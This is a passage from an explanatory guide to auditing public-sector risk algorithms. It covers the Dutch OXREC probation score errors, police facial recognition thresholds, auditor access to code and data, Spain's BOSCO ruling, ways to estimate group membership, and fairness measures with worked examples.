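For general reoffending, 14.4% and 6.7% add up to the Inspectorate's estimate of about 21%. About two-thirds of these profiles should have been in a higher category. The other profiles also had wrong percentages, but the errors were too small to change the category. For example, a person with a risk of 35% instead of 37% is still in the medium category. The effect on violent reoffending was smaller because its formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners differ less.

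The 21% is a share of possible profiles, although the Inspectorate describes it as a share of cases. The simulation gives rare and common combinations of traits equal weight. Half of the profiles are of women, and half are presumably of people with a severe mental illness, which must be far more than among the people the service advises on.

This matters most for the finding that the correct category would usually have been higher. OXREC has four categories for time in detention, and three of them are for six months or more. If each category has equal weight, three-quarters of the profiles are people with long detentions, whose estimated risk the swap lowered. In the simulation, general reoffending was also underestimated in 75% of profiles, though the match could be a coincidence because the other faults affect the scores too. The balance between underestimates and overestimates may be quite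 different among real cases, because the service advises on many suspects and convicted people who have not been in prison, and the swap raised their estimated risk.

In the simulation, the software underestimated the risk in 75% of cases and overestimated it in 25%. The category was too low in 19% of the underestimates (14.4% of all cases) and too high in 27% of the overestimates (6.7% of all cases). If the software underestimated the risk in only 40% of real cases and overestimated it in 60%, with the same rates of wrong categories, a rough calculation gives a category that was too low in about 8% of cases and too high in about 16%. The total would change little, from 21% to 24%, but most of the wrong categories would have disadvantaged the suspect or offender.

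The simulation treats a calculation that includes migration background as correct, so it also counts the removal of that trait as an error. Repairing the software would therefore not bring the 21% down to zero, and the service could not lawfully restore the trait. The ministry nevertheless attributes the whole 21% to defects in implementation. Correcting one fault at a time and reporting how many categories changed at each step would have been more useful.

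Better still, the service could rerun the inputs it has stored since 2018 through the corrected software. Rerunning them could not add the missing diagnoses, but it could show how many real people the swap and the wrong drug weight had put in a category that was too high or too low.

### Where the "quarter" comes from

According to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the risk was wrongly assessed in about a quarter of recommendations. That figure does not appear in the full report. It may be the share of profiles with a wrong category for general reoffending, violent reoffending or both. That share must be between 21% (if every profile with a wrong violence category also had a wrong general one) and 27% (if none did). But the Inspectorate published no such calculation, so it may instead have rounded 21% up to a quarter.

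When a member of parliament asked about the "quarter", the state secretary for justice answered with 21% and 6%, which are the figures to quote (Van Bruggen, 2026, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*). The word "recommendations" is also misleading, because the Inspectorate simulated scores and did not examine what officers recommended.

### The warning about neighbourhood and income

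Removing migration background from OXREC did not settle whether it discriminates. In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because many people with a migration background live in certain neighbourhoods. The probation service replied that it did not ask about ethnicity, and the minister at the time argued that the score selected people by socio-economic status. Neither explained why the score could not also act as a stand-in for ethnicity.

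The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. Under its framework, an agency may use them only if it meets strict conditions, such as showing that they substantially improve the predictions, that no reasonable alternative exists and that the benefits outweigh the harm. The Inspectorate found that the service had met none of the requirements it checked and had taken no steps since 2020 to measure or reduce discrimination. It concluded that the current use of OXREC was prohibited.

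The service argued that the neighbourhood score changes the predicted risk by only 0 to 2% on average, which weakens its case for using the score. If the effect is that small, the score can hardly improve the predictions much, and leaving it out would do little harm. But a small change can move someone from medium to high if their risk is close to 50%. The effect of removing income is unknown.

Jessica Westerik, director of Reclassering Nederland, one of the three organisations, said that the service had taken the warning "very seriously" but that there was enough scientific evidence at the time for using both traits (DutchNews.nl, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026). In a set of parliamentary questions and answers (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026), the state secretary confirms that such traits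 are associated with reoffending and accepts that ignoring them can make estimates less realistic, but adds that their use needs justification, which the service is now investigating.

The Inspectorate did not measure how OXREC's scores differ by origin, so its report shows that the service failed to justify using the two traits, but not how large any disparity is. To measure the disparity, the service could retrain the model without the traits, compare the accuracy of the two versions, and have the national statistics office calculate the risk categories by origin.

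A data protection impact assessment would have been an obvious place to address the warning. European data protection law required one for OXREC and the three other risk scores the service uses, but the service had none. It had assessed its advisory process as a whole, but that assessment did not mention algorithms. An auditor who checked only whether an assessment existed could have recorded the requirement as met.

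### What officers were told about the score

The service's official position was that OXREC supports officers' judgement and does not replace it, but a training podcast told officers that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that officers who expected a medium risk but got a low score from OXREC could check whether the score was only a point or two below medium, and adjust their judgement accordingly. Officers did not learn enough about how OXREC works to recognise the people for whom it was less reliable, and the software did not show which traits had raised a score.

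Officers filled in OXREC just before giving their final judgement, and the software automatically copied the result into the report. The final judgement matched OXREC's category in 78% of cases. Of the five officers the Inspectorate interviewed, some gave OXREC as much weight as their own assessment or followed it when in doubt. Others stressed that they still had to justify their conclusions in full and could depart from the score.

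The 78% does not measure how far officers followed the score, because they may have reached the same conclusion independently. The Inspectorate did not examine whether OXREC changed the advice officers gave or how prosecutors and courts used that advice. It found 97 published judgments that mention an OXREC estimate, but the courts publish only some of their judgments, and a judgment can mention an estimate that did not affect the sentence.

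Researchers could estimate how many past judgements the faults affected by comparing officers' judgements of similar people before and after each of two changes. The service corrected the swap in autumn 2025 and stopped using OXREC in February 2026. If judgements of non-prisoners became milder once the software stopped overestimating their risk, officers had probably been following the score. Van Bruggen argues that the effect on advice is impossible to establish afterwards because nobody can reconstruct a human judgement. That is true of individual cases, so the study could not identify which judgements were affected.

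The state secretary answered no when asked whether anyone had demonstrably received an unjustly heavy sentence because of an algorithm. That answer offers little reassurance, because nobody has investigated the effect on sentences. Westerik told Dutch television that she could not rule out early releases or longer sentences but thought them very unlikely.

### Three scores for sex offences

The service uses three other scores for men suspected or convicted of sex offences. STATIC-99R adds up points for ten facts that treatment cannot change, such as age and previous convictions. STABLE-2007 covers 13 factors that can change, such as impulsive behaviour, and ACUTE-2007 covers seven that can change quickly, such as access to potential victims. Officers used STATIC-99R about 1,500 times a year, STABLE-2007 about 1,100 times and ACUTE-2007 about 400 times.

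The Inspectorate found no errors in how the software calculated these scores, but it found little evidence that the scores work for the people the service assesses. The developers built STATIC-99R mainly on North American data from 1957 to 2007. Researchers had tested it on Dutch prisoners and patients from 1995 to 2002 and found an AUC of 0.74, but they had not checked its calibration. The service had no Dutch validation of the other two.

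The software also does not combine the scores into a single category, which the manuals require when officers use more than one of them. The combined category is the STATIC-99R category, moved up or down one level if STABLE-2007 is high or low, with a similar adjustment for ACUTE-2007. Officers have to work this out themselves, and they may get it wrong.

The categories are easy to misread. On STATIC-99R, "high" starts at a 19.6% risk of reoffending, but officers see only the category and the points. On OXREC, a risk of 25% would be low for general reoffending and medium for violence. An officer used to OXREC could therefore take "high" on STATIC-99R to mean a much greater risk than it does. Officers who assess sex offenders do get about six months of special training.

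The Inspectorate concluded that the service could not demonstrate that it was using the three scores responsibly. This is milder than its finding that the service was not using OXREC responsibly. The service continues to use the three scores while it works on improvements.

### The pause

The Inspectorate told the service and the ministry its provisional findings in mid-2025, but the service did not pause OXREC until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. Van Bruggen explains that the service first had to agree new working methods to protect the quality of advice. At the usual rate, officers would have used OXREC about 25,000 times in those seven months, although the service repaired the swap partway through. It could at least have warned officers in July that the scores were wrong.

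During the pause, officers assess the risk of reoffending with a structured questionnaire, and a colleague may check the result. The ministry wants the service to resume using OXREC once all the improvements are in place. These include a full verification of the software, a data protection impact assessment and rules for regular evaluation. The ministry set no date, and expected to report to parliament on progress in autumn 2026. A restart would only be safe if the service also validated the corrected version on recent Dutch cases, because the 2018 study tested OXREC on people from 2011 and 2012.

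### Thresholds in British police face searches

Software that works as designed can still treat people differently than it did in a test if the agency changes a setting. British police, for example, use facial recognition software that compares a face with a list of images, gives each comparison a similarity score, and reports a possible match when the score is above a threshold. With a lower threshold, the software finds more of the people the police are looking for but also produces more false matches.

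The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the live camera software of the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police in its *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023). At a threshold of 0.6 and with a watchlist of 10,000 people, about one in 6,000 passers-by who were not on the list would set off a false alert. The differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant at 0.6, but Black people had significantly more false alerts at 0.58 and 0.56. The Metropolitan Police has said it uses a threshold of 0.6 or higher.

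False alerts are rare at a setting of 0.6, so a test may find no significant difference between groups only because it produced too few false alerts to reveal one. Police forces should therefore also record false alerts by group in real use.

Searches of the Police National Database, which compare an image from an investigation with custody photos, use different software. The Home Office published the laboratory's test of this software in December 2025. At a low threshold, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, a difference that a comparison by ethnicity alone would have hidden.

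*The Guardian* reported that month that police chiefs had learned of the problem in 2024 and raised the threshold, but reversed the decision about a month later after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. Without a record of how many of the lost matches were correct, nobody can tell how much useful evidence the police lost. The Home Office and the police chiefs would not disclose the threshold then in use, so outsiders could not tell which of the laboratory's error rates applied.

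An agency needs to log the software version, the threshold, the size of the image list, the date of each change and the person who approved it. An auditor can then match each search to test results for the same version and threshold, and list any periods without a test.

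## Getting the code, the records and the group data

An auditor's findings depend on what the agency and its vendor hand over. The Dutch inspectors found the swapped formulas in OXREC because they had the program code and could compare it with the published formula. They had no records connecting the scores to sentences, so nobody knows whether the errors made any sentence longer.

| What the auditor gets | What it makes testable | What it leaves open |
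|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Whether the agency approved and tested the system for its current use | Whether the running software matches the documents |
| The ability to run the system | How the result changes when one input changes | What happens with inputs nobody tried |
| Code and, for a learned model, its weights (the numbers it derived from past cases) | Whether the instructions follow the law or the published formula | Whether the input data are correct |
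| Case records | Whom the system flagged and what the agency then found | Why an official decided as they did |
| Logs of human decisions | How often officials depart from the score | What they would have decided without it |
| Group attributes | Whether flags and errors fall more heavily on some groups | What causes the difference |

Many agencies cannot supply everything in the table. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as optional and that many organisations lack proper logs. Gaps in the records can also bias the audit's results if they are more common for some groups than for others.

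### Testing a system from outside

A vendor that wants to keep its software secret may let auditors enter test cases and see the results, but nothing more. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that this "black-box" access is too weak for a thorough audit. "Grey-box" access adds some internal information, and "white-box" access lets auditors inspect the whole model, including its weights. The paper also introduces "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

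Their main objection is that black-box auditors find only the faults that the test cases happen to trigger. Suppose the score in Lena Novak's city adds 30 points for anyone who changed both address and bank account in the month before applying, and one applicant in 5,000 has done so. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen applications has an 82% chance of including none of these people ((1 − 1/5,000)^1,000 = 0.82), while someone with the code could find the rule on a single line.

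Black-box auditors cannot examine parts of a system separately. If a filter removes some applications before the model scores the rest, they cannot tell whether the filter or the model caused a disparity. A developer who knows the test cases can adjust the system's answers to those cases without fixing the fault. Auditors who change inputs to work out the reason for a decision often identify the wrong cause.

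The argument is strongest for large generative models, because nobody can try every possible text. Many government systems, however, are small enough to test completely. DUO's formula allowed only 160 combinations of traits, and the OXREC inspectors calculated all 2.9 million possible profiles. Running every combination shows what such a program does with each one, but not why someone chose those inputs.

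*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and stresses that it works for any type of model, tests how the actual system behaves and exposes fewer secrets. The two papers therefore agree that auditors must at least be able to run the system, and differ mainly in how much more access they would require. For most government software, auditors will learn more from documents, code and case records than from model weights, because a score with a dozen inputs has little internal structure to examine. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had. Readers need to know this because a finding of no bias is weak evidence if the auditors could only enter a few hundred test cases.

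### What vendors disclose when governments ask

Governments often rely on vendors' own descriptions of their systems. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that American state and local governments send to vendors. The form was developed by the GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public organisations. The researchers interviewed nine people who worked for vendors and ten who worked in the public sector. Two of the researchers also scored 39 completed FactSheets on a scale from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3.

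Vendors were best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score on this. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Other vendors gave figures that a buyer could not interpret, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing. None of the reported tests used a public dataset, so buyers could not easily compare products.

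The interviews help to explain the gaps. The coalition keeps a public register of FactSheets, and vendors saw the form partly as advertising but also feared that competitors would read it. One said of its methods, "that's our edge". Some vendors could not have answered fully because they had built their product on another company's model and did not know what data it had been trained on.

The researchers scored how much vendors disclosed, but not whether it was true. The products also included chatbots and tools for reviewing building permits, so vendors of fraud scores might answer differently. But those vendors have the same reasons for secrecy and probably more to lose from disclosure. Kuehnert and colleagues advise governments to use FactSheets to start a conversation, not as the sole basis for a quality certificate. For an auditor, a FactSheet is a useful list of claims to check. A vendor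 that reports 90% accuracy should have a file of test cases and results that the auditor can request.

### Secrecy and contract terms

Vendors have some good reasons for secrecy. Competitors could copy their methods, and documents they give an American agency may become public under records laws. But secrecy can keep an agency from understanding its own system. Barcelona's employment agency, for example, has no access to its platform's matching logic. Kuehnert and colleagues cite an earlier study of records requests to 42 American agencies, which found that governments consistently lacked basic facts such as what data a system was trained on.

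Confidential access would meet many of the vendors' objections. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run tests on the vendor's servers without being able to copy the model, or work at the vendor's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants. Auditors could also sign confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors normally do.

An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. To secure a later audit, the contract should include at least these terms:

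- The agency, its audit office, regulators and any experts they hire may examine the system.
- The vendor provides documentation, code or weights, and a test copy of the exact version in use.
- The agency owns its data, scores and logs, and can export them in a usable format even after the contract ends.
- The vendor secures the same access from its own suppliers, or states before the sale what it cannot obtain.
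- The vendor announces every change and keeps earlier versions.
- Auditors protect trade secrets but may publish their methods and findings without the vendor's approval.
- The vendor must give access by a fixed deadline and pays a penalty if it does not.

The term on suppliers will be the hardest to get when a product relies on a large company's general-purpose model. The agency can still test the combined product on its own cases, but it should decide before buying whether this testing is enough for the intended use. A small town also has little power to insist on any of these terms. A coalition would help its members more by agreeing on a common contract than by producing another questionnaire.

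### The ruling on BOSCO

A government that owns its software cannot blame a vendor for keeping the code secret. Spain's energy ministry tried other arguments for withholding the code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. An electricity company enters an applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a green or red flag. The company must follow the result, and a refusal comes without reasons.

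Civio, a non-profit in Madrid, requested BOSCO's source code in 2018 after rejected applicants contacted the group. Spain's transparency council told the ministry to release the technical specification and test results, but not the code. In 2019, Civio reported that BOSCO was refusing people who were entitled to the discount. FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026) describes one of them, a retired widow who qualified through her status even if her income was above the limit.

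A program could wrongly reject a pensioner if it checked income first and stopped before it reached the rule for pensioners. The specification might list both rules correctly, so an auditor would need the code to see that the program never applied the second one.

Two lower courts sided with the state, which cited copyright and security. The state owned the copyright in BOSCO, and Spanish law lets agencies withhold information to protect intellectual property. A ministry IT official warned that attackers could search the code for an unknown weakness and use it before anyone noticed. They might then reach data on applicants' income, disabilities or experience of gender violence, or get into connected tax and social security databases. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre added that revealing source code makes any program's vulnerabilities more severe.

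The Supreme Court overturned those decisions in September 2025. In the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the judges accept that copyright covers BOSCO and that disclosure carries some security risk, but hold that neither is enough to justify secrecy. Copyright mainly exists to reward creators and help them recover their costs, and the state created BOSCO to carry out a public duty, not to compete in a market. The security risk applies to all software, so treating it as decisive would have ended all access to public source code. Outside scrutiny can also reveal weaknesses the agency has missed, and the code contains no applicants' data.

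In favor of disclosure, the judges considered that BOSCO decides on a social right without giving reasons, that one error is repeated in many cases, and that no independent authority was checking such programs. They ordered the state to give Civio the code. They also suggested ways to limit misuse of the state's copyright, such as a ban on sharing the code or a duty of confidentiality, but did not impose any. A strict duty of confidentiality could stop Civio from publishing a faulty line of code, so such a duty would need an exception for findings.

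The judges said that transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code, so the ruling does not open all government code in Spain, and each new request may lead to another dispute. Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, reports that Civio was preparing requests to other agencies that August, including in social security and employment services, and planned to document the agencies' arguments for refusing. Courts elsewhere in Europe may decide differently. FSFE points to a Dutch ruling that kept secret the code of an app for watching parliamentary debates.

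Even with the code, Civio could not count how many people BOSCO had wrongly refused. About 1.5 million households got the discount after everyone had to reapply, compared with 2.4 million before and an estimated 4.5 million who were entitled to it. But the rules had also become stricter, and many people may never have applied. An auditor would need records of the refused applications to separate these causes.

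### Linking records to a statistics office

An auditor who has the code and case records may still be unable to tell whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, because many agencies do not record ethnicity. European data protection law restricts the use of ethnicity data, with exceptions that include statistical research under safeguards.

In countries with a good population register, the national statistics office can often help. The agency sends the office a list of people with their scores and outcomes. The office matches the list to its own data on origin and returns only group totals, so the auditor never learns any individual's origin. The auditor has to accept the register's categories, however. Country of birth, for instance, indicates little about the ethnicity of someone whose grandparents migrated. The office may also withhold figures for small groups.

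In March 2024, the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit published *Preventing prejudice*, its first review of the risk profile DUO used in its student-grant checks. DUO did not record students' origin, so Algorithm Audit could compare students by education, age and distance from their parents' home, but not by migration background. Statistics Netherlands then supplied group figures on the origin of more than 300,000 students for an addendum in May. The figures showed that students with a non-European migration background were overrepresented among those the profile rated as high risk and those DUO selected for a home visit.

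An auditor must ask the statistics office to count high-risk students separately for each group. Holstege and colleagues reported that 50% of the students in the most-flagged cluster were high-risk and 41% had a non-European migration background. Those two figures alone would fit a cluster in which all the students with that background were high-risk, or one in which none were.

The government apologised in March 2024. The compensation it announced that November was for more than 10,000 current and former students.

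### Asking a sample

Auditors can also survey a sample of people about their background. This lets people describe themselves, and it can cover traits that no register holds, such as religion. But people who have been investigated for fraud may not want to tell the government their ethnicity.

Suppose the system flagged 20 of 100 people in a group. If 40% of the flagged people and 60% of the unflagged people reply to a survey, the auditors hear from 8 flagged people and 48 unflagged people, and the flag rate appears to be 14% instead of 20%. They can correct for this because the agency knows whom it flagged. They count each flagged respondent as 1/0.4 = 2.5 people and each unflagged respondent as 1/0.6 = 1.67, which restores the 20 and the 80. The correction fails if flagged people from one ethnic group are less willing to reply than flagged people from another. It is therefore better for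 an independent institute to send the survey than for the agency's fraud department to do so.

### Estimating groups from names and addresses

Without a register or a survey, auditors can estimate each person's group from their name and address. Suppose 60% of people with a certain person's surname belong to group B, so the odds that this person does are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If group B members are twice as likely as other people to live in the person's neighbourhood, the odds double to 3, a probability of 75%. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are independent within each group, which is only roughly true.

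Errors in these estimates can make a disparity look smaller or larger. In the first example of Lena's city, the system flagged 800 of the 8,000 people in group A and 400 of the 2,000 in group B. An auditor doesn't know who belongs to which group and uses a method that wrongly puts 800 people from group A in group B and 400 from group B in group A.

| | True groups | Errors unrelated to flags | Errors related to flags |
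|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in group A | 10.0% | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| Flagged in group B | 20.0% | 16.7% | 24.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 10.0 | 6.1 | 16.0 |
| Ratio of B to A | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

In the middle column, the system flagged the misplaced people at the same rate as the rest of their true group. The estimated group B then contains 1,600 real members, 320 of them flagged, and 800 people from group A, 80 of them flagged. Its flag rate is therefore 400 out of 2,400, or 16.7%, and mixing the groups makes their rates look closer than they are.

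In the last column, the 800 misplaced people from group A live mostly in poor neighbourhoods that the score targets, and the system flagged 200 of them. The 400 misplaced people from group B live elsewhere, and it flagged only 20. The estimated group B now has 380 + 200 = 580 flags among 2,400 people, or 24.2%, and the gap has grown even though the method made the same number of errors as before.

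The overall accuracy of a method for estimating people's group does not show which way it distorts the result. Auditors need a smaller set of people whose true group they know to check whether the method's errors are related to the flags. They should also keep the estimates out of case files, where an official might treat a guess about someone's ethnicity as a fact.

### Race and tax audits in the United States

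The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, does not record taxpayers' race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, a team of academics and Treasury economists, estimated race from names and neighbourhoods. They had confidential data on about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits.

The researchers calculated the disparity in two ways to account for errors in the estimates of race. One method weights each taxpayer by the estimated probability that they are Black. It understates the disparity if, among people with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often. The other method fits a line through audit rates at different probabilities. It overstates the disparity if, within each racial group, the IRS more often audits people with a high estimated probability of being Black,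 for example because of where they live. If both conditions hold, the true disparity lies between the two results. The researchers tested the conditions on taxpayers whose race they knew from North Carolina voter registrations.

Researchers found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the disparity came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low and moderate incomes. In simulations of other ways to select these claimants, choosing those who had underreported the most tax would not have led to more audits of Black claimants, but focusing on wrongly claimed credits tended to.

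In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's initial research supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers at a disproportionate rate. That September the IRS announced that it would substantially reduce audits focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and several other credits. This reduces the burden on claimants, but the ratio between the audit rates of Black and other claimants could stay the same. Only a new estimate from later returns could show whether that ratio has fallen.

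### Data from another oversight body in Sweden

Journalists cannot require an agency to link its records or give them access to its tax files, but another public body may hold a copy of the data. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* investigated a machine-learning model that the Swedish Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) used to find wrongful claims for benefits paid to parents of sick children. The agency refused to give them details of the model, arguing that disclosing them could help people avoid detection.

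The journalists got their data from the Inspectorate for Social Insurance (ISF), which supervises the agency and had studied the model for a 2018 report. The dataset covered more than 6,000 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017, and recorded their sex, income, education and whether they had a foreign background. The model had selected most of them, but the agency had chosen about 1,000 at random. The random sample was especially valuable because it showed how common wrongful claims were in each demographic group, independent of the model's predictions.

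*Sweden's Suspicion Machine* (2024) reported that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a university degree. It also reported that the model wrongly flagged people in these groups more often. The inspectorate had concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally, but the agency disputed its analysis and kept using the model. The data were seven years old at publication, so they could not show how the 2024 model behaved. The agency could have settled that question by releasing newer data, but instead it insisted that its system complied with the law.

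Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an investigation in June 2025. The agency that ran the system stopped using it during the investigation, and IMY closed the case that November because the risks had ended. IMY did not rule on whether the model was lawful.

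## Choosing a fairness measure that fits the harm

Auditors who have the case records and group data still need to decide which numbers to compare. They should start from the harm, because different harms fall on different people. For example, only people whose claims are correct can be wrongfully investigated, so auditors should count how many of those people the system flagged.

| Harm | Who can suffer it | What to compare between groups |
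|---|---|---|
| An investigation of any kind | Everyone the system scores | Selection rate |
| A wrongful investigation | People whose claims are correct | False positive rate |
| A wrongful refusal of help | Applicants who are entitled to it | Share refused, a false negative rate |
| Being overlooked for support | Everyone who needs it, including people who never applied | Share missed, also a false negative rate |

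The measures in the last two rows can give very different results. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups are entitled to a rent discount. In one group 900 apply, in the other 500, and the agency wrongly refuses 10% of the applicants in each. An audit of refusals would find no difference between the groups. But 19% of the first group and 55% of the second go without the discount, which matters if the agency bought its software to find people who miss out.

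For *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector. All of them compared selection rates, and error rates where they had the data. Some organisations used a ready-made decision tree to pick a measure, while others first described the harm in plain language and then looked for a measure that matched it. Weerts warns that an organisation must be able to explain why a measure suits its system, which is easier if it has already described the harm. She also notes that a selective check counts as a disadvantage under Dutch discrimination law even if no penalty follows. An audit of a fraud score should therefore report selection rates as well as false positive rates.

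### The formulas on one example

Suppose Lena Novak's city improves its fraud score. The city now flags 600 people in group A instead of 800, and 300 in group B instead of 400, but still catches 240 incorrect claims in group A and 120 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claim, flagged (true positive, TP) | 240 | 120 |
| Correct claim, flagged (false positive, FP) | 360 | 180 |
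| Incorrect claim, not flagged (false negative, FN) | 160 | 80 |
| Correct claim, not flagged (true negative, TN) | 7,240 | 1,620 |
| All claimants | 8,000 | 2,000 |

Most fairness measures are fractions made from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all | 7.5% | 15% |
| Impact ratio | selection rate / reference group's selection rate | 1 (reference) | 2.0 |
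| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 4.7% | 10% |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 40% | 40% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 40% | 40% |

Precision is again equal, and the score flags 60% of incorrect claims in each group. Group B's false positive rate is still about twice group A's.

Calibration concerns the score itself, before anyone sets a threshold. A score is calibrated across groups if, at every score s:

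share of incorrect claims among people in A with score s = share of incorrect claims among people in B with score s

Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can still have different precision across groups. Suppose half of the flagged people in group A have a predicted risk of 30% and half have 50%, which gives a precision of 40%. If 250 of the 300 flagged people in group B have a risk of 50% and the other 50 have 30%, precision there is 47%, although each score means the same risk in both groups. Calibration also does not show who gets selected, so Weerts considers it less useful for a discrimination test than selection and error rates. It can still help auditors find the cause of a gap.

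### Why the false positive rates differ

The difference in false positive rates follows from the other numbers. Let N be the number of people in a group and p the base rate, so the group has p × N incorrect claims. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those claims that the score detects, or 1 minus the false negative rate. Positive predictive value (PPV) is another name for precision.

1. The score correctly flags TPR × p × N people.
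2. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, and false ones make up the remaining 1 − PPV. There are therefore (1 − PPV) / PPV false flags for every correct one, or 1.5 at a precision of 40%.
3. The group has (1 − p) × N correct claims. Dividing the number of false flags by this gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 0.05/0.95 × 0.6/0.4 × 0.6 = 4.7% for group A and 0.10/0.90 × 0.6/0.4 × 0.6 = 10% for group B. Only the first factor differs. Incorrect claims are twice as common in group B, so finding 60% of them takes twice as many flags per head. Because precision is the same in both groups, group B also gets twice as many false flags per head.

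The city could bring group B's false positive rate down to 4.7%, but precision or the share of incorrect claims detected would also have to change. If precision stayed at 40%, the score would detect only 28% of group B's incorrect claims, 57 instead of 120. If detection stayed at 60%, precision would have to rise to 58%, which would require a score that predicts better for that group. The city could also equalise the rates by wrongly flagging 760 people in group A instead of 360. This would help nobody in group B, and Weerts gives this kind of levelling down as a reason not to tune a system to a single number.

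### What the impossibility results show

Chouldechova used this formula to explain the dispute over the COMPAS reoffending score. ProPublica had found that the score's error rates differed between Black and white defendants, and the vendor had replied that its precision was equal for both groups. She analysed 6,150 Black and white defendants from the Florida county ProPublica had studied, where 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended. The score was roughly calibrated, and its precision was about equal at the thresholds in dispute. Because the two groups reoffended at different rates, their false positive rates, false negative rates or both then had to differ, so ProPublica and the vendor had both described the same data correctly.

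Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the scores themselves, without a threshold. They set three conditions:

- Within each group, a predicted risk of 30% means that 30% of those people turn out to be positive cases.
- People who are positive cases have the same average score in both groups.
- People who are not positive cases also have the same average score in both groups.

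A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even nearly meeting them requires near-perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to caseworkers who estimate risks in their heads.

An agency could easily misuse these results to excuse any gap. They prove that some gap must exist, but the formula also gives its expected size. In the example, the base rates account for a false positive rate about 2.1 times as high in group B as in group A. If the score had wrongly flagged 360 people in group B instead of 180, the group's false positive rate would have been 20%, more than four times group A's, and its precision would have dropped to 25%. The base rates could not account for a gap that large, so the auditors should look for a fault in the score or the data.

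The proofs also take the base rates as given, although an agency's records of incorrect claims may be wrong. They do not establish which measure to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. An agency may decide that equal error rates matter more than equal precision. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

### How the reference group, threshold and pass mark change the verdict

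Even after auditors have chosen a measure, three other choices can reverse the result. One is the comparison group. In the example, group B makes up 20% of claimants but receives 33% of the flags (300 of 900), so it is overrepresented. If group B makes up 35% of the city's residents, an auditor who compares the flags with the whole population will find no problem. The claimants are the right comparison because the score can flag only them. For fraud checks on small businesses, Weerts similarly recommends comparing with the ethnic make-up of that sector rather than the whole country.

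Applicants are sometimes the wrong group to compare with the people hired. If a city's job adverts put women off, women will be underrepresented among the applicants, and an auditor may do better to compare the people hired with everyone qualified for the work.

Changing the threshold can also reverse an audit's finding. At a threshold of 60, the city flags 7.5% of group A and 15% of group B. If the city loses most of its investigators and raises the threshold to 80, it flags only 90 people in group A (1.1%) and 10 in group B (0.5%). Group A's selection rate is then more than twice group B's, although nobody has changed the score.

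Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show that scarcity alone can have a similar effect on support. They model a system that serves the highest-ranked category first and moves down until the money runs out. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each. The top category contains 90 people from the first group and 10 from the second, and the next category contains 400 from each. With 900 places, the city helps 49% of the first group and 41% of the second, a ratio of 0.84. With 100 places, it helps 9% and 1%, a ratio of 0.11. The budget cut turns a pass at the 0.80 threshold into a clear failure, although the gap is eight percentage points in both cases. Someone from the second group is now only one-ninth as likely to get help as someone from the first. Auditors should report both the ratio and the gap, because the gap alone would miss this change.

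Whether a score meets a pass mark such as the four-fifths rule's 0.80 also depends on what the auditors count. If they count the people the city flags, the rates are 7.5% for group A and 15% for group B, and the ratio of 0.50 fails. If they count the people the city doesn't flag, the rates are 92.5% and 85%, and the ratio of 0.92 passes. An agency can therefore get a passing result by describing its fraud score as a tool for finding trustworthy claimants.

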